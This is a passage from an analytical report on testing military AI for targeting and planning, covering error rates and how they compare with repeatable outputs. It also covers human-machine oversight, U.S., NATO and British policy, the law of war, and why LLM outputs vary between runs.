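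Advocates of tested error rates would give the officers and the software the same cases and compare their mistakes. This works for vehicle identification, where a patrol can establish what each vehicle was, but not for the casualty scenarios, which have no agreed answer to count mistakes against. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says nobody can state the number that would convert military value into permitted civilian casualties.

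### Rare errors and missing trials

The 3/n formula requires a very large number of trials when a single failure could kill many people. To show that such a failure has a probability below one in a million, the usual limit for "improbable" in the Pentagon's system safety standard, testers would need three million trials without a failure. At one live trial a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years. A computer can score stored images much faster, but nobody is likely to have three million different images of vehicles with confirmed identities.

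One reply is to combine safeguards. Calloway describes a safeguard in the guidance kit that prevents a shell from detonating if it will not land close enough to its target. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless vehicle in at most one in a thousand cases, and a second sensor misses at most one in a thousand of those errors. Together they let through at most one error in a million cases. If the two fail independently, testers can support both figures with about 6,000 error-free trials in total.

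The weak point is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently, because fog that degrades the camera's images may also degrade the second sensor's readings. To test the second sensor on the classifier's mistakes, testers would need about 3,000 misidentified vehicles. If the classifier misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand, collecting them would take about three million images. Staging cases would take less work, but testers would have to guess which situations confuse the classifier.

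A single error rate also counts all mistakes equally. A classifier might be right 99 percent of the time and still mistake every ambulance for a launcher, if ambulances were rare in the test. Testers can report a separate error rate for each kind of vehicle, but they would need about 300 trials without an error on ambulances alone to support a claim that the rate for ambulances is below 1 percent.

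### Conditions outside the test

Even for munitions, the Defense Science Board found no systematic method for measuring how often U.S. weapons fail in combat. The services tested stored munitions mostly under ideal conditions, such as on hard desert soil, although age, storage, angle of impact and terrain can all lower reliability. DOT&E reported reliability problems with a version of the Excalibur guided shell at −45 degrees Fahrenheit and with the largest propellant charge. A single reliability figure for the shell would have hidden both problems.

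Engineers know to test a shell in the cold and with a heavy charge, but they have a harder time listing the conditions that affect a neural network. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that extending autonomous targeting to cities and ground combat needs urgent attention from policymakers, though it accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

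A change in the mix of vehicles can mislead a commander even if the classifier has the same error rates as in testing. Suppose it finds 97 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 99 percent of its alerts are correct. In a district with one launcher for every 999 other vehicles, only about 9 percent are correct.

The meaning of a pattern can change too. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine software that ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, although a civilian logistics operation now produces the same pattern. Testing the software on more cases from the earlier conflicts would only make the testers more confident in an error rate that no longer applied.

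Advocates can reply that an error rate is meant to apply only under its stated conditions. The Defense Science Board recommended testing munitions in a wider range of realistic environments and recording where each type was used, and an army could do the same for software. It could also check a random sample of alerts during a campaign and suspend the system if the error rate rose. These checks would protect later targets better than early ones, because the army has to observe some errors before it notices the increase.

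Someone also has to notice when conditions have changed. Stadelmann and colleagues propose a short check for missing data, degraded inputs or anything new, any of which would trigger closer review. Their account of machine learning supports the use of error rates, but they do not think accuracy in testing is enough to justify trust in deployment, and they want people to stay actively involved in decisions.

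### An average and a single strike

A commander has to justify each strike they order, so a success rate over thousands of other images can seem irrelevant. Médecins Sans Frontières writes in its guide to humanitarian law that a commander must assess the foreseeable harm to civilians from a given attack before it begins.

According to the Defense Science Board, targeting experts already include known failure rates when they estimate the harm that unexploded bomblets could do at a particular target. But a fuze's failure rate concerns what may happen after a commander has chosen to attack. A classifier's alert is part of her reason for attacking, so if it is wrong, she may have had no lawful reason to strike.

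Testers can replace the single average for all images with more specific figures, such as how often alerts with scores between 0.80 and 0.85 turned out to be launchers when the vehicle stood under trees in winter. This gives the officer a figure much closer to her own case, but it also divides the test data into small groups. Ten kinds of terrain and five kinds of vehicle make 50 combinations, and testers would need about 15,000 error-free trials in total to support a 1 percent limit for each combination. Even then, two vehicles in the same group can differ in some way that nobody recorded, such as a fuel company's name on one of the doors.

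## The case for judging people and machine together

An officer who looks closely at the drone image might notice the fuel company's name on the door, even if no tester thought of that detail. Whether she looks closely depends on how many alerts she has already handled, how the screen presents them and how much she trusts the software. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs the U.S. Army War College Press, argues that an army should therefore judge the people, software, data and procedures as one system. He made this argument in August 2026 in a short article and a monograph, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026).

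Pfaff accepts "accurate, robust, and repeated results" as a standard for classifiers but objects to applying it to plans and to forecasts of an enemy's intentions.

### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff takes his main distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and computing power often help to find it. Identifying a vehicle and matching a radio signal to a known transmitter are both puzzles. A mystery, such as whether an enemy commander is bluffing, may stay unresolved however much data the staff collects. Pfaff writes in his article that mysteries have no objectively correct solution. The monograph makes the more cautious claim that a mystery may have a solution, but people may be unable to tell when they have found it.

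Pfaff gives the example of armoured vehicles in a valley, spaced too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. A model flags the pattern as unusual. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and they search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either idea. Philosophers call this abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising observation to the most plausible explanation. That explanation can still be wrong, because the right one may not have occurred to anyone.

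The result of an operation doesn't show whether the plan was sound either, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. When Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines in the Vicksburg campaign, he broke the accepted principles of his day and won. Pfaff acknowledges that this may have been a gamble and points out that Grant had no independent way to estimate his chances.

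The line between puzzles and mysteries is not always sharp. A staff can often establish later whether an enemy reserve moved south by noon. If a system assigns a 70 percent chance to many such events, about seven in ten should happen, so testers can score its forecasts in bulk even though a single forecast tells them little. Pfaff's distinction applies better to whole plans, because nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have achieved.

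### Three tests of fit

Pfaff proposes fit as an alternative standard, borrowing the term from biology. A mosquito, for example, has a far simpler mind than a human but senses what it needs to survive. He divides the fit of a military system into three parts and proposes thirteen measures for them.

Representational fit concerns the picture that the system gives the staff. The picture should be accurate at the right level of detail, show how uncertain it is and help people understand the situation. The system should also absorb new kinds of data, and it should not emit so many radio signals that the enemy can find the command post. To measure how well it detects unusual patterns, Pfaff suggests the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of real anomalies that the system finds:

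F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 40 real anomalies and the system raises 50 alerts, 30 of them correct, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67. Calculating these scores requires knowing which anomalies were real, so this part of fit is an ordinary test against ground truth.

To assess inferential fit, the staff lists competing hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and scores how well each explains the evidence. The staff also checks whether each hypothesis contradicts itself or what higher headquarters knows, whether it follows the factors that matter now, and whether it reduces uncertainty enough for the commander to act.

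Adaptive fit covers what happens once people start acting on the system's output: the quality of the decisions, how well the system learns from their results, and whether the staff reconsiders its options and even its goals. Pfaff wants staffs to rescore all the measures in every decision cycle and watch the trend.

### One plan under both standards

Suppose a planning aid recommends that a brigade cross a river at a northern ford before dawn, while a smaller force feints at a bridge to the south. The plan depends on the enemy's reserve moving towards the bridge, which the software estimates is 70 percent likely.

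| | Accurate, repeated results | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | Run the request again and see whether the same plan comes back. Recalculate march times and fuel. Look up how often similar forecasts came true, and in what conditions. | Check that the screen shows the age of the last sighting of the reserve. Score other explanations for its position. Ask whether 70 percent is enough for this commander. Agree on a sign that the feint has failed. |
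| After the operation | Compare the forecast march times, fuel use and enemy movements with the real ones. Add the results to the system's record and correct any faults. | Find out how soon the staff noticed what the reserve was doing, and whether it changed the plan. Score every measure again and compare the scores with the last cycle. |

Now suppose the reserve stays put and the crossing fails. The staff can learn from the first column that a march time was wrong, but they can't learn much about the forecast, because a sound 70 percent forecast still turns out wrong three times in ten. The checks for fit might reveal that a scout reported the reserve's position at three in the morning and nobody told the commander until five. Neither set of checks would show whether another plan would have worked.

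Pfaff and the advocates of determinism agree on much of the first column. One of his sources is a paper co-written by William Barry, who helped propose axiomatic AI. Pfaff complains that Donovan, Scale AI's planning platform, lacks tools for calculation and mapping, so it would guess a movement rate instead of calculating it. Connecting the LLM to a route-planning program would address this complaint. Pfaff also thinks people can reasonably trust tools they don't fully understand if the tools are calibrated and colleagues routinely check and challenge the results. Like the War College team, he leaves the final decision to the commander.

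Pfaff and the War College team disagree about probabilistic answers. Pfaff writes that, with a good enough model and good data, it is unclear why such an answer should be inferior to a calculated one. A calculated march time is better because an officer can check it step by step, but there may be no way to calculate an enemy's intentions. Pfaff also wants the machine to suggest explanations, which the War College team would leave to the commander.

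### How reliable machines weaken attention

Pfaff also worries about what a reliable machine does to the people who supervise it. He takes this argument from *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by John Zerilli and co-authors. The machine may be too fast and complex for supervisors to follow. Their attention fades when they only watch a display, and their skills decay without use. They also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even if they know it sometimes fails. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, and that people often watch a failure-prone system more carefully.

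The concern is much older than current AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, cites Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in. It adds that users can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention. An officer's click on "approve" is therefore weak evidence that she checked anything.

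A more accurate machine can make the team of officer and machine less accurate. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5 percent of vehicles and the officer catches 80 percent of its mistakes, so 1 percent of vehicles end up wrongly identified. A new version is wrong about only 2 percent, but the officer relaxes and catches only 30 percent of its mistakes, so the share wrongly identified rises to 1.4 percent. If the machine's error rate fell to 0.5 percent, the team would do better than it did with the original classifier even if the officer caught nothing. The argument for judging them together is therefore strongest for machines that are good but still need supervision, and it is a poor reason to buy a less accurate machine.

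This argument also concerns reliability rather than repeatability, but repeatability could add to the problem. An officer who doubts an alert may run the image again, get the same 0.83, and treat it as independent confirmation.

Pfaff thinks designers cannot remove this paradox and should build systems that warn people about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers more specific remedies. Users can record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, and organisations can measure how well oversight works. An army could test oversight by slipping images of known vehicles into an officer's normal work and counting the mistakes that get past both her and the classifier.

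### Handlers instead of users

Wood also focuses on the human-machine team, but he starts from explainable AI. He argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who build a system or diagnose its faults. A soldier in combat has little time to read them, and an explanation short enough to use will probably omit some of the factors behind the decision. The soldier mostly needs to know when the system is likely to go wrong.

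Wood compares the operator of a military AI system to the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who has never worked with it. Wood wants dedicated handlers who train with a particular system, or with a small group of linked systems. He fears that armies could treat explainability as a "check box" and give explainable systems to people who barely know them.

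Wood's main example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. He blames a poor interface, bad communication between units and overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. He thinks explaining how Aegis worked would not have addressed any of these problems.

Wood argues that determinism has a similar limit, because nobody knows in advance which inputs even a deterministic machine will meet on a mission. Yet his own proposal needs some of the stability that advocates of determinism want. A handler's experience is useful only while the system behaves as it did in training, and an update that changes the weights may alter its behavior so much that her experience no longer applies. Wood avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that the system does not learn during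 operations. His analogy with dog handlers also weakens with scale, since a handler watches one dog, while copies of one classifier may sort images for a whole army and all make the same mistakes.

### Deterministic models of war

Gallitelli argues against deterministic models of war using three points from Clausewitz. Counting troops and weapons leaves out courage and the will to fight, each side reacts to the other in ways neither can foresee, and much of the information commanders receive is wrong.

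He finds that COA-GPT, the experimental planning aid, lacks all three. Its scoring system adds 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain, subtracts 10 for losing or withdrawing friendly units, and counts casualties on both sides. A plan that kills many enemies could therefore outscore an encirclement that avoids needless fighting. COA-GPT also gives each unit a single order at the start. When tested in the strategy game StarCraft II, it lost more friendly forces than methods that kept updating their orders.

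Gallitelli wants a new version to attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to its plans, using techniques such as Monte Carlo simulation, which runs one plan many times with different random events. He calls numbers indispensable for working out how large a force a task needs.

Gallitelli's argument counts against deterministic models of war but not against deterministic software. A Monte Carlo simulation that starts from a recorded seed can produce the same result on every rerun, such as the crossing succeeding in 640 of 1,000 simulated battles, even though chance plays a large part in each battle. COA-GPT is nearly the reverse, because its LLM's answers can vary while the scoring of its plans leaves no room for chance. An army could therefore meet Gallitelli's demand and still insist on repeatable software.

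### Scores, pass marks and responsibility

Fit is hard to score. Two officers may disagree about how plausible a hypothesis is, and Pfaff concedes that the measure of whether the hypothesis justifies action may be subjective, since it depends on how much risk the commander accepts. He argues that an army needs only a "good-enough" fit, one better than its competitors', and that repeated scoring should improve the assessment over time. But a trend means little if the scorers change, and officers change posts often. Scores may also rise only because the staff has grown used to the software.

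Pfaff makes this harder by adopting "cognitive resonance", a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Software that always recommended what a commander expected would score close to 1. Pfaff wants soldiers to challenge the machine and warns that judging its output by experience can reinforce bias, so high resonance alone cannot count as success.

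An acquisition official choosing between two products would get thirteen measures from Pfaff, but no weights, pass mark or scores from any real system. A contract cannot easily require a better fit than the enemy's. A more practical test could build on Gallitelli's proposal for live exercises in which both sides plan with AI. The official could compare staffs that use the product with similar staffs that don't, and require the first group to win more often. If that group won 60 percent of the exercises, about 80 exercises would be needed before evenly matched staffs had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a result. Few armies could afford that many live exercises, though simulated ones would cost less. The pass mark would also be a tested success rate again, this time for the whole team.

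Pfaff admits that he has no answer to the question of responsibility. He writes that if no single mind holds the knowledge behind a decision, attributing it to one commander is "no longer straightforward". Armies now hold commanders responsible for what they should have known. Under that rule, a commander might refuse to use a system she cannot fully understand. If armies held her responsible only for what she was able to know, the machine's opacity could become an excuse for human failure.

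Gallitelli would hold the human commander responsible in every case. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold a handler responsible for a dog's mistakes, although he notes a gap in the law on animals in combat. A board investigating the failed river crossing would hold the brigade commander responsible under Gallitelli's rule, but under Wood's analogy it could hold the staff officer who worked with the planning aid responsible.

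## What military policy and the law of war require

A military AI system can meet the main rules that now govern it even if its output varies from run to run. U.S., British and NATO policies call for systems that are reliable, traceable and well tested, and the law of war requires that commanders be able to foresee and limit an attack's effects. But a test result or legal review applies only to the version examined, so the rules still give armies a reason to control a system's configuration.

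### The operative words

In February 2020 the U.S. Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles requiring the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles cover planning aids as well as weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats them and adds rules for weapons. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also covers the intelligence agencies. NATO adopted six principles in 2021. The British Ministry of Defence published five in 2022, and its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), tells staff how to put them into practice.

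| Text | Applies to | Words closest to a demand for repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. ethical principles (2020) | All Department of Defense AI | "explicit, well-defined uses"; "transparent and auditable methodologies" |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | U.S. autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "function as anticipated"; "sufficiently robust" |
| Presidential Memorandum 11 (2026) | U.S. military and intelligence AI | "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" |
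| NATO principles (2021) | AI used by NATO and its members | "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
| British principles (2022) | Ministry of Defence AI | "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" |

A system can "function as anticipated" without being repeatable, because people can anticipate behaviour that varies, as a howitzer crew anticipates the scatter of its rounds.

The words "as required" in the memorandum's definition of reliability leave the standard to whoever writes the specification. Without them, "without failure" would be a strict standard, since every classifier makes mistakes. Under the memorandum, one programme office could require the same decision every time testers rerun a stored image, so a system that changed its decision would be unreliable. Another could require correct answers in 97 of 100 cases and ignore such changes.

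The American principle of traceability requires only that relevant personnel understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. A programme could satisfy this with good records of a classifier's training even if nobody saved the image or the weights behind a particular alert. Britain's principle of "understanding" also covers a system's outputs, but it does not require those outputs to be repeatable, since a staff officer can understand that a planning aid offers different options each time and use it accordingly.

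### What Directive 3000.09 asks of weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding risk by never engaging a target. This is close to what advocates of tested error rates want, although the directive gives no numbers and instead has a senior research official oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

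The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Two runs of the same weapon could strike different enemy vehicles inside the area and both comply.

Advocates of determinism can cite the directive's rules on changes to weapons. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, testers must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. The directive describes a weapon as moving between "operating states", and a change to the matrix of possible transitions may require retesting the whole system. This description fits software with a few modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking, better than it fits a neural network. The matrix also specifies only which transitions are possible, without requiring the same input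 to always trigger the same one.

Other provisions favour change over stability. Before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how much change that takes, so officials have to decide whether a weapon with a retrained classifier is still the one they approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

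### Weapons and software that only advises

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it can cover software on one platform but not the same software on another. Suppose the classifier that marks possible missile launchers runs on an armed drone. The drone probably counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator, who then decides whether to attack. It must be tested but does not need the senior review. If the classifier runs on an unarmed surveillance drone, the directive does not cover it, even if the officer then sends another aircraft to destroy the vehicle, with the same risk to people in a fuel tanker mistaken for a launcher.

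The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) also covers AI-enabled systems that are not weapons, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. An LLM that drafts courses of action therefore falls outside both documents as issued, and so would a general model such as Claude, which U.S. Central Command used in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The ethical principles and the presidential memorandum still apply, but they give testers far less detail.

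The manual tells testers to study variation in the systems it does cover. It describes AI models as "often complex and stochastic" and asks testers to consider that training on the same data several times may produce different models. This variation arises from retraining rather than from running one model twice. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware, which is a question of reproducibility.

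The manual's approach to performance is mostly statistical. Testers measure how often a system does its task correctly and how often it does something unintended. They use test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The test data must also include cases unlike those in training. The manual extends the evaluation to the human-machine team, including its workload and screen design, which is closer to Pfaff's view.

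How much testing is enough remains an open problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that methods for assessing them are still emerging.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's memorandum gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so parts of the directive's 2023 text may no longer apply.

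The instructions for the update do not mention determinism. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Pentagon must then review it every year. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A new definition could affect repeatability more than a new principle would, because it could determine whether the directive's test rules cover targeting software.

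The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule matters for repeatability because a contract that enforced it would stop a supplier from replacing a model overnight, as OpenAI could have done during William Barry's wargames.

The rule does not require one version of a model to give the same answer twice. Because the rule uses the word "materially", a supplier might also treat a change to its server software as routine maintenance and not ask for approval, even though some outputs shift. An army that wants repeatable outputs would have to define a material change more precisely in the contract, for example as any change that alters a decision on an agreed set of test inputs.

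The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that this places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The people who rely on a system would therefore do most of the checking. The memorandum also ordered a general policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September and, by 3 October, standard test methods for internal review, either of which could fill the gap for planning aids.

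### A new model within 30 days

The armed forces are also under orders to change their models more often. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) calls for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release" and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old" and must be able to support rapid updates at every level.

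Each new model changes the weights and usually other parts of the configuration, so a validation result for the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one. Testers would have to run ten trials a day to complete, within 30 days, the 300 error-free trials needed to support a 1 percent limit on the error rate. They would have to run more each day because security checks and installation also take some of that time. Supporting separate limits for each terrain and vehicle would take 15,000 trials, or 500 a day.

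A computer can score stored images quickly, so the number of trials is not the main obstacle for an image classifier. But the target concerns commercial models, which officers mostly use for text, planning and analysis. Many of these tasks have no answer key, so a person may have to judge each answer. At 20 minutes each, 300 answers would take 100 hours.

The strategy also makes it easier to skip tests. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with certification and contracting rules. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. Directive 3000.09 and the test manual are department policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of them, but it could not waive the law of war.

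Supporters of the target can answer that keeping an old model also has drawbacks. If a new version misidentifies 2 percent of vehicles and the old one 5 percent, an army that keeps the old version for stability accepts three more mistakes in every hundred vehicles. An enemy who has learned to fool the old version will also benefit if it stays in service. These are good reasons to update, but only if testing shows that the new version is better at the military task.

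The strategy is compatible with repeatability in principle. A commander could freeze one version for the length of an operation and switch to a newer one afterwards, and the department could store each old version so that investigators can replay its decisions. The strategy requires neither step, but it does require the department to measure how fast it deploys models, so a programme manager who delays an update to finish testing will look slow by that measure.

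### What the GAO found

Written principles have little effect unless someone turns them into requirements for particular systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon was doing this. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the central Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's approach to safe and trustworthy AI. The armed services and defence agencies carry it out. In 2022 the department set 64 lines of effort for this work.

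GAO surveyed ten of these services and agencies between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results:

- Four respondents had no requirements for their system that matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven expected monitoring.
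- Four had not identified operational risks, while six had.

No one can hold a system to a traceability requirement that was never written, and an office that does not monitor outputs is unlikely to notice when an update changes them. GAO cautions, however, that the survey's ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The offices responsible for the systems also supplied the answers, so the survey shows what those offices had planned or written down, not how the systems behaved.

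GAO found that the central office also had problems with collaboration and staffing. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and by February 2026 the responsible division had filled three of its ten posts. Its records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed.

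Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This bears on repeatability because an office without that information may not know which version of a model produced an output. It then could not hold the configuration fixed or check whether a supplier had done so.

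### NATO, Britain and the UN talks

NATO's principle of reliability closely follows the American one. It requires each application to have a well-defined use and to be tested for safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. The alliance kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, but they are political commitments, so each member still decides what tests to run. An ally that demanded bit-identical outputs and one that accepted a tested error rate could both claim to follow the principles, which would be a problem if the two shared a targeting system.

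JSP 936 is more binding on the British Ministry of Defence because it turns general principles into duties for named roles, including senior officers responsible for AI. The British principle of reliability requires systems to be "demonstrably" reliable, so the team that wants to use a system must show that it is reliable. The team can do this with statistics from realistic trials.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which state that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 they adopted by consensus a report that calls for controlling these weapons by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits resemble those in Directive 3000.09.

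Drafts of a possible agreement, circulated in 2024 and 2025, add "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the idea that users must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The negotiators' mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. A new protocol takes effect only six months after the twentieth state consents to it, so no protocol from that conference could be in force yet, and the existing law of war still governs these weapons.

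### Does the law of war require determinism?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts such reviews as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

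The protocol also sets duties for each attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives. It rules out weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize harm to civilians.

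An advocate of determinism could argue from these duties that only a deterministic weapon can be lawful. Lawyers can approve a weapon only if they can foresee its effects, and a commander can judge expected harm only if she can foresee them too. If a weapon may do something different each time, the argument goes, neither can foresee its effects.

The third step is mistaken because it treats foreseeing a weapon's effects as the same as foreseeing its output on each run. Lawyers can approve artillery because tests have established how widely the shells scatter. The legal test concerns harm that a commander may *expect*, which allows for probabilities. Suppose a weapon can attack at most five vehicles and misidentifies no more than 1 percent of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is at most 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁵). A commander can weigh that figure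 against the number of civilians nearby and the value of the target.

Determinism would not make a weapon's effects foreseeable, because nobody knows in advance which images its seeker will receive over a town. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines as those whose *effects* people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That ban could cover a deterministic weapon used among civilian traffic, but might not cover one whose target choice varies at random if it can search only two square kilometres of desert for 20 minutes and the commander has good evidence that no civilians are there.

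The law requires a weapon's behaviour to stay within bounds that hold from one use to the next. This is close to the loosest meaning of repeatability, a stable distribution of decisions. If an update raises the rate of misidentification from 1 to 4 percent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike among five vehicles rises to 18.5 percent, and a commander who relies on the old figure underestimates the risk. An army therefore needs to know when the configuration has changed and must test or review the weapon again if the change could affect its lawful use. Frequent updates are harder to reconcile with this duty than a small flip rate already measured in testing.

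There is a good legal case for making some parts of a weapon deterministic. If a weapon is lawful only because it stays inside an area, the software that enforces the boundary matters more than the software that ranks targets. Ordinary code can compare the weapon's position with the boundary and block an attack outside it, and engineers can check that rule far more thoroughly than a neural network. Determinism would remove one way for the limit to fail, but it would not guarantee the limit, because jamming could still give the code a false position.

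### Duties that apply to decision support

Article 36 covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare". That clearly includes a missile's seeker, which is part of a weapon, and probably excludes a program that drafts briefings. The status of software that nominates targets is less clear. Some lawyers argue that it is a means or method of warfare because it helps determine whom an army attacks. If Article 36 is read narrowly enough to exclude such software, an army could field it without any weapon review, however much its outputs varied.

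The duties of distinction and precaution apply in either case, because they fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, not on their tools. The officer who sees a score of 0.83 must still do everything feasible to verify that the vehicle is a military objective. Rerunning the image through a deterministic classifier would not help her. Sending another drone to look from a different angle might, if she has one and there is time to wait.

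The legal test is whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision with the information available at the time, so two commanders need not reach the same one. An inquiry into the strike on the fuel tanker would examine what the screen showed the officer, how old the image was, what she knew about the classifier's errors and what else she could have checked. A log of those facts would help her more than being able to reproduce the classifier's score of 0.83 a year later.

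## Why AI outputs vary between runs and how to stop it

An investigator who reruns the drone image a year later can be sure of getting the same score of 0.83 only if everything that produced it is unchanged. In the formula y = f(x, w, c, s), the things that can change are the seed s, the supplier's weights w, the input x when a system fetches live data, and many parts of the configuration c, including the load on a server. Engineers know how to remove most of this variation, but some fixes slow the system down and others work only for someone who controls the equipment.

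### Random sampling

LLMs vary partly because their designers want them to. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a planning aid is about to name a ford and gives "northern" a score of 2 and "southern" 1, with no other serious candidate. At a temperature of 1, it will write "northern" 73 percent of the time, so two runs will name different fords 39 percent of the time. At 0.5, they will differ 21 percent of the time. At 0, they should never differ, because the software always picks the token with the highest score.

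Engineers can also keep the random choices and make them repeatable with a recorded seed. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had each of three LLMs write 512 answers to maths problems at a temperature of 1. When they generated the answers again with the same seeds, every one matched the original bit for bit, even though they had changed the other requests on the server.

They managed this only because they had also made the model's arithmetic repeatable. A fixed seed or a temperature of 0 gives repeatable output only if the model's scores are the same on every run, and on an ordinary server they often aren't.

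### Arithmetic that depends on the order

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example in double precision, a format that keeps about 16 significant digits:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

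0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the 16 digits stored for 10²⁰, so the computer loses it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

LLMs usually run in a much coarser format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. The true sum is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because the computer rounds each of them away. Each score in an LLM depends on a very large number of such additions.

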